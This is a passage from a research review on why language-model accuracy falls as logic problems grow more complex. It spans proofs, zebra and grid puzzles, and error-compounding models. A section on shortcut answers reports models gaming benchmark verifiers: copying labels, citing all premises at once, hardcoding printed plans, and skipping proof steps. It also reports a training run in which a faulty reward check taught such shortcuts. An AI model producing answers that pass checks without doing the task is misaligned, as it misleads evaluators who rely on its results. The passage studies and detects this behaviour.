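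Recording only the first error exaggerates this shift, though. If a proof has a grammar error on line 3, the checker stops there and misses a logical error on line 10. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that failed proofs from weaker models often contained both kinds of error. Stronger models may therefore make fewer logical errors than weaker ones, even though logical errors account for a larger share of their failures.

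Some of the logical errors come from a bad plan. One problem asked for a proof of "A and C" from four premises, and the hard part was proving A. GPT-5 planned to derive "if A then C", which is easy, and then prove A by considering the two cases of the premise "not C, or A". The second case gives A immediately. In the first case C is false, so "if A then C" means that A is false, but the proof needs A to be true.

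Other errors seem to be lapses, since models often reject the same faulty step when it is presented on its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and find it even in the best models. A wrong step in a long proof therefore doesn't always mean that the model lacks the relevant logical knowledge.

### Accuracy on larger problems

In the circuit task, these failures grow with the size of the problem. Each problem describes a small circuit, with one premise per gate, such as "if gate 1 works, its output is the opposite of A". Other premises imply that the circuit's output should be true but state that it is false, and the model has to prove that at least one gate is broken. A typical problem has 10 premises and 18 basic statements, which allow 262,144 combinations of true and false. The proofs are about ten times as long as in the easy task.

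Arkoudas and Batzoglou grouped the 200 problems by size, measured by the number of logical connectives and basic statements, with at least 30 problems in each group. Under the lenient checker, the accuracy of the 12 best models falls as problems get larger, but at very different rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro stays close to perfect even on the largest problems, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 decline somewhat faster. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro start lower and drop steeply, and all but Gemini 3 Pro end below 40%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 already do badly on the smallest problems.

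Arkoudas and Batzoglou take the gentle curves as a sign of "a qualitatively more scalable reasoning architecture". A simpler explanation may be that all 200 problems follow one template, so a model that discovers the method can reuse it on larger circuits. Larger problems would then need longer proofs but not much more search. Under either explanation, the size at which accuracy collapses depends heavily on the model, and the best models of early 2026 had not reached it on this task.

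Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest small mistakes but solved only 14% of the problems, so its main difficulty must have been finding the proofs. About 3.9% of its lines needed repairs, compared with 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Across models, the typical proof was about 1.5 times as long as the typical correct proof, because some models kept writing long after their reasoning had gone wrong. Others wrote an outline and left out the argument. Half of DeepSeek-V3's 200 proofs contained words such as "omit", "skip" or "brevity", as did 65 of o4-mini's and 62 of o3's. In one proof, DeepSeek-V3 replaced the whole argument with a comment that the steps were too long to include.

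A harder version of the gap-filling task suggests that proof length alone doesn't explain why the strongest models fail. Its 50 proofs have a median length of 399 lines. GPT-5.4 completed 51% of them, GPT-5.2 35%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25% and Claude Opus 4.5 none. For the three models that completed any, success had almost no correlation with proof length. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suspect that the amount of missing material in each gap matters more. With only 50 problems, a modest effect of length could easily go unnoticed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low score also shows that a model whose accuracy falls slowly with complexity on one task may not do as well on another.

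### Errors in formal translation

Some researchers ask a model only to translate a problem into formal notation and leave the reasoning to a solver. The model then has little or no searching to do, so its errors show how accurately it can state a problem.

McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning*, divide these errors into syntactic and semantic ones. Causes of syntactic errors include wrong symbols, English mixed into the code, and outside knowledge the model adds, such as "integer divisible by 2" in place of "even number". They call a semantic error shallow if a program can correct it without seeing the original text. For example, a model might translate "cats swim" as a fact about a single thing called "cats" instead of a rule about every cat. Correcting a deep error, such as a reversed if-then rule, requires comparing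 the translation with the original. They developed these categories for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which are now several generations old.

Thatikonda and colleagues give a more detailed list of syntactic errors in small models. One common mistake is to use a relation inconsistently, for example by writing `Sees(Tiger, Mouse)` in one place and `Sees(Mouse)` in another. They also trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 4B for the translation task and tested it on two sets of questions. When the premises were naturally worded, 66% of its translations ran and 37% gave the correct answer, so 29% ran but gave a wrong answer. When the questions were in simple templated English, 99% ran and 97% gave the correct answer.

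Semantic errors are more persistent in larger models. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, asked six models to turn scheduling problems and logic puzzles into Python programs or solver code. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model received the error message and could try again up to five times. The retries removed most of the crashes but did not help with programs that ran and produced a wrong plan, because there was no error message to send back.

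Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 incorrect programs by hand, half from Qwen3 and half from GPT-5, looking for missing constraints, wrongly stated constraints and search errors. Wrongly stated constraints accounted for most of the failures, and for 95% of Qwen3's. Many were simple misreadings, such as treating the start of a time slot as its end.

These errors add up as problems grow. Amonkar and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem type, accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half that on the fifth with the fewest, even with the extra attempts. The work of translation grows only in proportion to the text, whereas the number of possible plans grows exponentially. But each added constraint is another one the model can misstate, so accuracy can fall steeply even when the model doesn't need to search.

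*Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) tested seven models on logic questions, including versions with irrelevant sentences or with premises that contradict common knowledge. Detailed error messages reduced syntax errors but did not improve overall accuracy. Similarly, most of the o3-mini answers that became valid on SLR-Bench were still wrong.

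### Shortcut answers

A wrong answer can also get full marks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues illustrate the problem with two trains:

```
has_car(train0, car0).   car_color(car0, red).    eastbound(train0).
has_car(train1, car1).   car_color(car1, blue).   westbound(train1).
```

A correct answer is the red-car rule, `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).` A shortcut answer is `eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`, which only copies the labels from the question. Both answers pass the original judge, which checks that the answer makes train0 eastbound and doesn't make train1 eastbound.

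Helff and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from real rules with the renaming test behind the leaderboard's scores, which they call Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. The judge first runs the model's answer on the original problem. It then renames every train and car, so that train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, keeps colours and other properties the same, and runs the answer again. The rule about red cars still works because t1 has a red car, but the copied labels fail because they refer to a train0 that no longer exists. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on models whose internal workings are secret.

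On one item, GPT-5 Mini took an obvious shortcut and listed ten trains as eastbound. GPT-5 wrote something that looks more like a rule, `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1); … ; has_car(T, car10_1).`, where the semicolons mean "or", but it identifies each eastbound train by naming one of its cars. Helff and colleagues think that training may be pushing models to hide their shortcuts. However, the prompt asks for a rule, so GPT-5 may just have been putting its list into the requested form, and the answers alone can't show which explanation is right.

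Shortcuts are much more common on difficult items. Across all the models in the paper, Helff and colleagues counted 40 in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. This is a serious problem for a graded benchmark, because the judge's errors are concentrated where models are doing worst. The next table uses the shortcut counts from the leaderboard to work out what each model would have scored if shortcuts had counted as correct:

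| Model | Shortcuts | Basic (%) | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano (medium effort) | Counted as correct | 99 | 89 | 71 | 77 |
| GPT-5 Nano (medium effort) | Counted as wrong | 99 | 74 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5 Mini (high effort) | Counted as correct | 100 | 100 | 83 | 68 |
| GPT-5 Mini (high effort) | Counted as wrong | 100 | 100 | 74 | 44 |
| o3-mini | Counted as correct | 100 | 96 | 58 | 51 |
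| o3-mini | Counted as wrong | 100 | 96 | 43 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | Counted as correct | 100 | 100 | 78 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | Counted as wrong | 100 | 100 | 77 | 50 |

GPT-5 Nano found a real rule for only 3% of the hard-tier items. With the original check, however, its accuracy would appear to level off at over 70%, and it would beat GPT-5 on that tier by 27 points.

The first SLR-Bench paper used the original check, so shortcuts could have inflated its scores. The effect must have been small for o3-mini, at least, because the paper reports a score of only 7% on the hard tier, or about 18 correct answers. The leaderboard records 102 shortcuts for o3-mini on that tier, so either the model wrote far fewer shortcuts the first time, or the earlier judge rejected such lists as invalid. Such rejections would also explain part of o3-mini's low syntax score in the paper.

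GPT-5 Nano produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, so the total is not very representative of the models as a group. GPT-5 produced four. On the leaderboard, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash produced none, so not all recent reasoning models have this problem.

Helff and colleagues also argue that shortcuts increase as a model reasons more. GPT-5 Mini fits this pattern, with no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Other models on the leaderboard don't. GPT-5 Nano rose from 70 to 368 and then fell to 325, and gpt-oss-120b rose from 4 to 57 and then fell to 11.

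Helff and colleagues mainly attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model for passing. If the check has a gap, training can teach the model to exploit it. The models that they believe had no such training, including GPT-4o and Ministral-3, produced no shortcuts. They are presuming this for OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't publish the details of its training. The method doesn't always lead to shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B, an open model that had this training, produced none, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of it, produced 13.

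A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps, with identical settings except for the check used to calculate the reward. The first copy was trained with the original check and the second with the check that renames the trains. For about 250 steps, the first copy scored about the same on both checks. After that, its score on the original check kept rising while its score on the renamed trains levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a scale of 10 by the end. The second copy's gap stayed close to zero throughout.

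The experiment shows that a faulty check is enough to teach a model shortcuts, and that fixing the check prevents these particular ones. It used a small model and only one run of each kind, so it can't show how GPT-5 Nano learned to take shortcuts.

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still pass both checks with a long "or" rule that lists each eastbound train by its own combination of colours, lengths and loads, because renaming doesn't change these properties. The judge doesn't limit the length of a rule, so even the stricter scores are an upper limit on how often a model found the general pattern.

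Shortcuts also appear outside SLR-Bench. ProofGrid's hardest proof-writing problems use a version of NDL in which a single step can draw any conclusion that follows from the statements it cites. Arkoudas and Batzoglou limited each step to five cited statements because OpenAI's models had been citing all the premises at once and declaring the result proved. Amonkar and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked out a travel plan in its reasoning and then wrote a program that just printed it. Such a program can give the correct plan, but it contains none of the constraints, so running it doesn't check the plan.

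## Graded deduction and constraint puzzles

Accuracy falls with logical complexity on deduction tests and puzzles with fixed constraints, as it does on the rule-induction tasks in SLR-Bench. Researchers disagree about the shape of this decline. Some report that accuracy holds up to a critical point and then collapses, while other tests show a gradual decline. A sudden collapse would suggest that a model runs out of some capacity at a definite point, whereas many small difficulties adding up would produce a gradual decline.

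### A score for logical complexity

In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy stays fairly stable over some ranges of logical complexity and drops abruptly in between, which they compare to water freezing. To test this, they devised the Logical Complexity Metric (LoCM), which measures difficulty on a single scale.

Each of their items gives some premises and a statement, and the model must decide whether the statement is true, false or uncertain. They translate every premise into first-order logic, a notation with symbols for words such as "and", "not" and "every". The score of an item φ is:

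LoCM(φ) = f( Σ ω(o) × freq(o, φ) + γ × h(φ) )

Here o is a logical operator, freq(o, φ) is the number of times it occurs in the item, and ω(o) is its weight. The term h(φ) is the number of hops, or inference steps, between the premises and the answer, and γ is the weight of a hop. The function f is the square root. The weights are:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| and, or | 1 |
| every, some | 2 |
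| not | 2 |
| one hop | 2 |
| if … then, if and only if | 3 |
| either … or, but not both | 3.5 |

Suppose an item has these five premises:

- Ann is a grandparent. (0)
- Ann lives in town. (0)
- Every grandparent who lives in town has an invitation. (every 2, and 1, if–then 3: total 6)
- Everyone with an invitation gets either a photograph or a cake, but not both. (every 2, if–then 3, either–or 3.5: total 8.5)
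- Ann does not get a cake. (not: 2)

The statement to judge is that Ann gets a photograph. Showing this takes two hops, one to reach the invitation and one to rule out the cake, which add 4 to the raw score. The raw score is 6 + 8.5 + 2 + 4 = 20.5, and its square root gives a LoCM of about 4.5.

The longest example that Zhang and colleagues work through has twelve premises and seven hops. Its operators add up to 38.5 and its hops to 14, so counting alone reproduces the published LoCM of √52.5, or 7.25. Their definition also mentions how deeply the operators are nested, but depth has no separate term. A premise counts just as much if the proof doesn't need it.

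### Nine bins and sixteen models

Zhang and colleagues sorted their items into nine bins of rising LoCM and tested sixteen models from 2024 and 2025. Thirteen were open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The others were GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.1. The table gives the accuracy of five of them, and the average of all sixteen, in percent:

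| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95 | 85 | 75 | 60 | 54 | 37 | 39 | 37 | 33 |
| Qwen3 14B | 100 | 95 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 70 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 92 | 90 | 84 | 70 | 50 | 51 | 42 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95 | 91 | 87 | 83 | 70 | 70 | 59 | 54 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95 | 86 | 87 | 78 | 72 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| Average of 16 | 92 | 81 | 72 | 65 | 57 | 48 | 43 | 39 | 38 |

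The average falls gradually, losing between 6 and 10 points at each of the first six steps before levelling off. An average can hide sharp drops that occur at different places in different models, as it did on SLR-Bench, so the individual models are a better test. Gemma 3 27B fits the claim best, losing 3 points over the first three bins, 41 over the next three and 9 after that. Qwen3 14B has the largest drop between neighbouring bins of any model, at 25 points. GPT-4.1 Mini never loses more than 13 points at a step, and Qwen2.5 7B declines from the start.

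Even the Gemma curve is weak evidence of a critical point. Accuracy can't go above 100%, and guessing among three answers gives about 33%, so any curve between the two has to flatten at both ends and be steepest in the middle.

Zhang and colleagues mark one or two "critical intervals" on each model's curve, but they give no rule for finding them. The relevant step of their algorithm is just "Detect critical intervals", and the appendix sets no threshold for the size of a drop. By their count, the Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters have two intervals, while the smaller and larger ones have one. Some of this variation may be noise. Gemma 3 4B scores 31% in the eighth bin and 50% in the ninth, which is hard to explain unless the last bin has few items.

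They also report that accuracy converges on the one-third chance level. Nine of the sixteen models end within three points of it, but the other seven score 40% or more in the last bin, which holds the hardest items, either by reasoning or through a bias that happens to favor the correct answers.

### How much the scale explains

The correlation between LoCM and accuracy is −0.399, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Its strength is limited because each answer is scored only as right or wrong. If each bin held the same number of items, the smooth average curve in the table would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.37. The observed correlation is therefore compatible with a gradual decline in accuracy and is not evidence of a sudden drop.

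A more serious problem is that the formula adds little to simpler measures. The correlation with accuracy is −0.370 for the number of hops alone and −0.358 for the count of "and" and "or" alone. For the full formula without the square root, it is −0.391. All these quantities grow together as items get longer, so it's hard to say which makes an item difficult.

Length does not fully explain the loss of accuracy, however. Among items with about 14 to 17 premises, accuracy fell gradually from 78% to 67%, 62% and then 50% as LoCM rose from about 5 to nearly 10. This is the paper's best evidence that logical structure matters.

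Zhang and colleagues also fitted the scale to the results, searching for the operator weights that correlated best with accuracy on a separate set of items. They then compared five versions of f and chose the square root, which had the highest correlation and spread out the crowded low scores. This choice affects how steep a curve looks, because an increase in LoCM from 3 to 4 takes 7 points of raw score, while an increase from 8 to 9 takes 17. Equal drops in accuracy over these two intervals look equally steep on the LoCM scale, but on a raw-score axis the second would look less than half as steep as the first. A true jump would still appear after any such change of scale. Physical phase transitions also get sharper as the system grows, as does the threshold in random 3-SAT, a standard family of logic problems, but Zhang and colleagues don't show anything comparable.

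They conclude more broadly that the collapse comes from the architecture of current models, since step-by-step prompting and extra training raised accuracy without changing the level at which it began. But in their analysis of answer length, no answer was longer than 415 tokens, whereas reasoning models often write thousands. On SLR-Bench, long written reasoning did shift the start of the collapse, by about five levels.

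### Zebra puzzles

Logic grid puzzles, also known as zebra puzzles, give a clearer picture of what long working changes. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 of them. Each has a row of houses, and the solver must work out who lives in each one and what they drink, what their hobby is, and so on. One of the smallest has three houses and six clues:

- Arnold isn't in house 1.
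- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer isn't in house 1.
- The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker isn't in house 2.

Someone lives to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker can't be in house 1. The last clue excludes house 2, so Eric is in house 3 and the cook is in house 2. Arnold must then be the cook, which leaves Peter in house 1 with tea. Eric must be the photographer, and Peter is the gardener.

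This puzzle needs no guesswork, but larger ones often require the solver to assume something, follow the consequences until they contradict a clue, and go back. Lin and colleagues therefore measure difficulty in two ways. The first is the size of the search space, which is the number of ways to fill the grid before reading any clues. With N houses and M attributes it is (N!)^M, which gives 216 for the puzzle above and about 10¹⁷ for six houses with six attributes. The second is the number of conflicts, which they count by running Z3, a widely used solver, 32 times on each puzzle and recording how often it reaches a contradiction and has to back up. A puzzle can have a huge search space and no conflicts if its clues determine each entry in turn.

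The models saw one worked example, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every cell of the grid was right:

| Model | Under 10³ (%) | 10³ to 10⁶ (%) | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ (%) | Over 10¹⁰ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81 | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85 | 29 | 4 | 1 |
| o1-preview | 98 | 88 | 60 | 17 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98 | 96 | 74 | 29 |
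| o1 | 97 | 92 | 78 | 43 |

Lin and colleagues call this the "curse of complexity" and suggest that it reflects inherent limits, which is a stronger claim than their table supports. Among models that answer directly, size helped only on the smaller puzzles. Llama 3.1 405B has roughly fifty times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 39% of the smallest group and 1% of the next. The reasoning models kept most of their accuracy for one or two groups longer. These were the best systems of early 2025, and the results for o1 are the best of three runs. Several generations of stronger models have appeared since, so the table doesn't show where the limit is now.

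When GPT-4o had 128 tries at each puzzle, it got at least one right answer on 93% of puzzles in the second group, compared with 88% for o1-preview in a single try. In the third group, GPT-4o solved 2.5% of puzzles in one try and 49% in 128 tries. If every puzzle in that group had offered the same 2.5% chance each time, 128 tries would have solved about 96% of them. GPT-4o instead failed every time on about half, so its failures were not just random slips. Picking out the correct attempt was also difficult. A vote among 32 answers raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy only from 32% to 38%.

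GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens per puzzle, while o1-preview wrote about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview used roughly 400 tokens per conflict, so its reasoning grew with difficulty. Past 30 conflicts its reasoning stopped getting longer, although the puzzles kept getting harder. Lin and colleagues think the model had reached its maximum capacity for reasoning. A limit on length, or a learned habit of stopping, would produce the same plateau.

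### Twenty-one grid puzzles

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found the sharpest drops in accuracy when they tested models on 21 types of grid puzzle from a collection by the programmer Simon Tatham. Each type has four difficulty levels, called trivial, human easy, human normal and human hard. GPT-5 solved 84%, 70%, 58% and 6% of the puzzles at these levels. Kimi K2, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 77%, 56%, 41% and 1%.

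In Light Up, the player places lamps on a grid so that light reaches every open square but no lamp shines on another. Some of the walls have a number that fixes how many lamps must touch them. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 had the same scores:

| Difficulty | Grid | Solved by each model | GPT-5 tokens | Kimi K2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 3×3 | 5 of 5 | 1,657 | 2,337 |
| Human easy | 5×5 | 5 of 5 | 7,587 | 12,333 |
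| Human normal | 7×7 | 5 of 5 | 16,346 | 31,802 |
| Human hard | 14×14 | 0 of 5 | 29,066 | 65,536 |

Each cell has only five puzzles, so the apparent drop from perfect accuracy to zero could reflect a much smaller change in the true success rate. A model with a true success rate of 55% solves all five about one time in twenty, and one with a rate of 45% fails all five just as often. The levels are also too far apart to show whether the decline is gradual, since the grid grows from 49 squares to 196 in the last step, with no 9×9 or 11×11 puzzle in between.

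Kimi K2 probably scored zero because it reached an output limit. It averaged exactly 65,536 tokens, a power of two, so it must have reached the limit on all five puzzles. It had the same average on four other types of hard puzzle. GPT-5's average doesn't show such a limit, but its working stopped growing in proportion to the task. It used about 330 tokens per square on the 7×7 grids. At that rate, a 14×14 grid would have needed around 65,000 tokens, more than twice what it wrote. On another puzzle, Magnets, GPT-5 went from five out of five to none while its average output fell from 14,494 tokens to 3,365. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that the hardest level exposes limits that more computation would not fix. That remains uncertain, because on many of the puzzles the models either reached an output limit or stopped early.

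Other zero scores seem unrelated to difficulty. All four models in the study failed every trivial Rect puzzle, which has a grid of two squares, yet GPT-5 solved all five at the next level. All four also failed every "human easy" Sudoku, while GPT-5 solved all the "human normal" ones. These failures are more likely due to a fault in how the prompt or the checker presents the puzzles than to a gap in the models' reasoning.

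Berdoz and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of the three open models on a puzzle called Tents. A language model extracted claims, such as "there is a tent in row 2, column 3", and a program checked most of them against the puzzle. In ten failed attempts, 78% of the claims were correct, compared with 90% in 35 successful attempts on grids of the same sizes. The failed attempts were also longer, with about 50% more claims, and their first wrong claim came about half as far into the chain of reasoning. In this small sample, models that failed typically made an early mistake and then did a lot of unproductive work.

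### A gentle slope

Some tasks get longer without becoming much harder. In the Personal Relation Task, the prompt lists who is the friend, enemy, parent and child of whom among six people. The model then has to resolve a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend". Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on phrases with two to five relations:

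| Model | Two relations (%) | Three (%) | Four (%) | Five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88 | 76 | 74 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92 | 83 | 79 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 92 | 95 | 90 | 89 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 94 | 93 | 84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| Average | 93.0 | 88.2 | 86.0 | 82.4 |

Average accuracy falls by two to five points for each added relation, but every model stays far above chance, which is one in six when the task is to name a person.

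Average accuracy falls more slowly as phrases grow longer than accuracy on the harder half of the questions, which ask for a person. The other half ask only for a formula, such as `friend(parent(amber))`, which often requires no more than rearranging the phrase. The models got 95% of the formulas right and 80% of the people. For the models that did not write out long working, this gap widened as phrases grew longer. Accuracy was lowest, at 66%, on questions that asked for the person and used arbitrary letters in place of names and relations.

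Even so, finding the person takes no search, because each relation is one lookup in a short list and has only one possible result. The phrases also vary little in length, and the longest has only three more relations than the shortest. Evelo and colleagues tested 32 participants on the two-relation phrases and found the opposite pattern. Participants identified the right person 83% of the time and the right formula 71% of the time.

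### GPT-5.5 on mechanisms

Nearly all the models discussed so far are from 2025 or earlier, but a September 2026 benchmark, *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026), shows that accuracy still falls for a stronger model. *MechReasoner* describes 18 physical mechanisms, such as electrical circuits and heat-conducting parts, by whether each quantity is positive, zero or negative, without giving numerical values. A law requiring several flows to balance holds if all of them are zero, or if at least one is positive and at least one is negative. Since the exact sizes are unknown, a mechanism can often behave in several ways, and a simulator lists them all.

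The 1,120 questions ask, for example, whether a story about the mechanism is possible, or whether one condition must always lead to another. One counterexample is enough to disprove a claim of the second kind, but the model may have to search for it among thousands of possible transitions (3,888 in one example). The models had no tools, and the longest prompt was almost 74,000 tokens long.

Gusicuma and Freitas split the questions of each type into four groups of similar size by complexity. GPT-5.5 answered 76.1% of the simplest group correctly and 38.0% of the most complex. Its accuracy was lower on the most complex group than on the simplest for all six question types, by 20 to 75 percentage points. Overall it got 61% right, compared with 32% for o3 and 5% for GPT-4.1. A conventional program that read the same prompts solved every question, so the prompts contain all the information needed.

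Nearly all of GPT-5.5's errors were semantic, and only 8 of its well over 400 failures were unusable answers. Many of the errors were near misses, because a question often asks for several judgments and counts as correct only if all of them are right. On the questions about possible stories, GPT-5.5 got 89% of the individual judgments right but only 36% of the complete sets.

Harder questions also have longer prompts and answers. Gusicuma and Freitas estimated how much of the drop in accuracy this extra length explains by comparing the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Across all nine models, the odds in the most complex group were 7% of those in the simplest. After they adjusted for length, the figure rose to 20%, so length explains only part of the drop.

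The adjusted odds seem to fall slowly at first and then steeply. Relative to the simplest group, they were 89% in the second group, 73% in the third and 20% in the fourth. The grouping may exaggerate the last drop, because each group holds about a quarter of the questions, and if a few questions are far more complex than the rest, they all land in the last group.

### Where the falls are steep

Across these tests, the steepest falls come where a harder level multiplies the possibilities a solver has to consider. The grid puzzles provide a rough comparison. GPT-5 solved every puzzle at the "human normal" level for nine of the 21 types. At the next level, it solved none in six of those nine, one out of five in two, and four out of five in Sudoku. The Sudoku grid stays at 9×9 and only the difficulty setting rises. In Towers, the grid grows only from 5×5 to 6×6, but GPT-5 went from five out of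 five to zero. A Towers solution must be a square in which no number repeats in a row or column. There are 161,280 such squares of size 5 and about 813 million of size 6, so a slightly larger grid can greatly enlarge the search. The comparison has limits, since DeepSeek V3.2, a weaker model, fell from five to zero on Sudoku even though the grid stayed the same size.

Accuracy declines gently when each level adds only one more lookup, as in the Personal Relation Task. Larger problems can also stay easy if the same method solves them all, which may be why the best models lost so little accuracy on ProofGrid's circuit problems.

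As on SLR-Bench, all-or-nothing scoring makes accuracy fall more steeply. GPT-4o filled in 50% of all cells in the zebra puzzles correctly but solved only 32% of the puzzles. But scoring can't be the only cause, because Zhang and colleagues' items require only a one-word answer and many models still fell to chance on them.

The spacing of the difficulty levels also affects how steep an accuracy curve looks. The search space grows by a factor of a thousand or more from one group of zebra puzzles to the next, and the last Light Up grid is four times the size of the one before. Distinguishing a sudden drop from a steady but steep decline requires closely spaced levels with many items at each. ZebraLogic comes closest, with 25 grid sizes and 40 puzzles of each size, but its published scores are for models that are now far from the best.

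Reasoning models also tend to lose accuracy where their reasoning stops getting longer as problems become more complex. This happened to o1-preview above 30 conflicts and to GPT-5 on the largest Light Up grids, while Kimi K2 reached its output limit. In all three cases, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model could not find the solution or stopped too soon.

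## Mathematical accounts of falling accuracy

Several simple mathematical models predict that accuracy falls steeply as logical complexity rises, but for different reasons: small errors that add up over many steps, scoring that requires every part of an answer to be right, limits on what a network can compute before it produces any text, and problems hard for any method. The resulting curves can look alike, but each model also makes predictions that researchers can check separately.

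### Errors that compound

Suppose a solution has N steps and is correct only if every step is. Its chance of being correct is the chance that the first step is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. If each of these chances is 1 − e, where e is the per-step error rate, then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^N

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 50-step solution is right 95% of the time and a 100-step solution 90% of the time, which is a gentle decline. The picture changes when the number of steps grows exponentially. The Tower of Hanoi needs 2^n − 1 moves for n discs, so the same error rate gives:

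| Discs | Moves | Chance of a correct solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97 |
| 8 | 255 | 77 |
| 9 | 511 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2 |

A model with this error rate would solve almost every puzzle with five discs and almost none with twelve, although its reliability on each move stays the same. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to one in ten thousand, therefore moves the point where accuracy falls to 50% only from between nine and ten discs to between twelve and thirteen.

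The formula is easy to test because accuracy at one puzzle size determines the predicted accuracy at every other size. If a model solves 77% of eight-disc puzzles, it should solve 36% of ten-disc ones. Its first mistake should also be as likely at move 20 of a large puzzle as at move 20 of a small one. If first mistakes come earlier in larger puzzles, the per-move error rate is rising with complexity, and compounding alone doesn't explain the fall in accuracy.

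A constant rate of accuracy loss fits some results from earlier benchmarks but not others. On Evelo and colleagues' Personal Relation Task, average accuracy is 93% for two relations. Losing 4% of the remaining accuracy with each further relation gives 89%, 86% and 82%, within about a point of the measured figures. In Tafjord and colleagues' proofs, the loss from each extra inference step grew from 0.9% to 5.1%. The steps may get harder, or longer proofs may contain more steps than their depth suggests, because a rule can have several conditions that each need a proof.

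A third case shows that the formula's prediction depends on what counts as an error. Saparov and He found that 93.2% of steps were valid. At that rate, about 70% of five-step proofs would contain no invalid step, yet accuracy in some of those tests was no better than chance. Most of the failures came from steps that were valid but unhelpful, so a per-step error rate has to include unhelpful steps as well as invalid ones.

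### Objections to a constant error rate

A common version of the compounding argument applies the formula to tokens instead of steps. With a 1% error rate per token, a 100-token answer would be right only 37% of the time, and longer answers would almost never be right. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens are easy to predict from the text around them. They separate out a small number of key tokens, such as logical operators and factual claims, that depend on distant context. If n tokens include k key ones, the formula becomes:

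P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

The error rate e_non for ordinary tokens is close to zero, so the result depends mostly on how k grows with length. The next table assumes that the model gets 2% of key tokens wrong and never makes a mistake on the others:

| Number of key tokens | 100 tokens (%) | 1,000 tokens (%) | 10,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 83 | 16 | 0 |
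| Square root of the length | 82 | 53 | 13 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the length | 87 | 82 | 76 |
| Never more than 10 | 82 | 82 | 82 |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect one of the last three patterns. But the main measurement they cite is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and a fixed share gives the first row, ordinary exponential decay with a smaller exponent. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their idea also suits essays better than puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where every move has to be right and the number of moves doubles with each added disc.

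They also argue that compounding can't explain why a majority vote among several answers often improves accuracy. This argument is weaker, because if 30% of solutions are correct and the other 70% reach many different wrong answers, the correct answer can still be the most common one.

Errors can also grow or shrink after they occur. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, treat an error as a quantity with a size. In the simplest case, each step adds a new error of size ε and multiplies the existing error by a factor g. After T steps the total is:

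ε × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(T−1))

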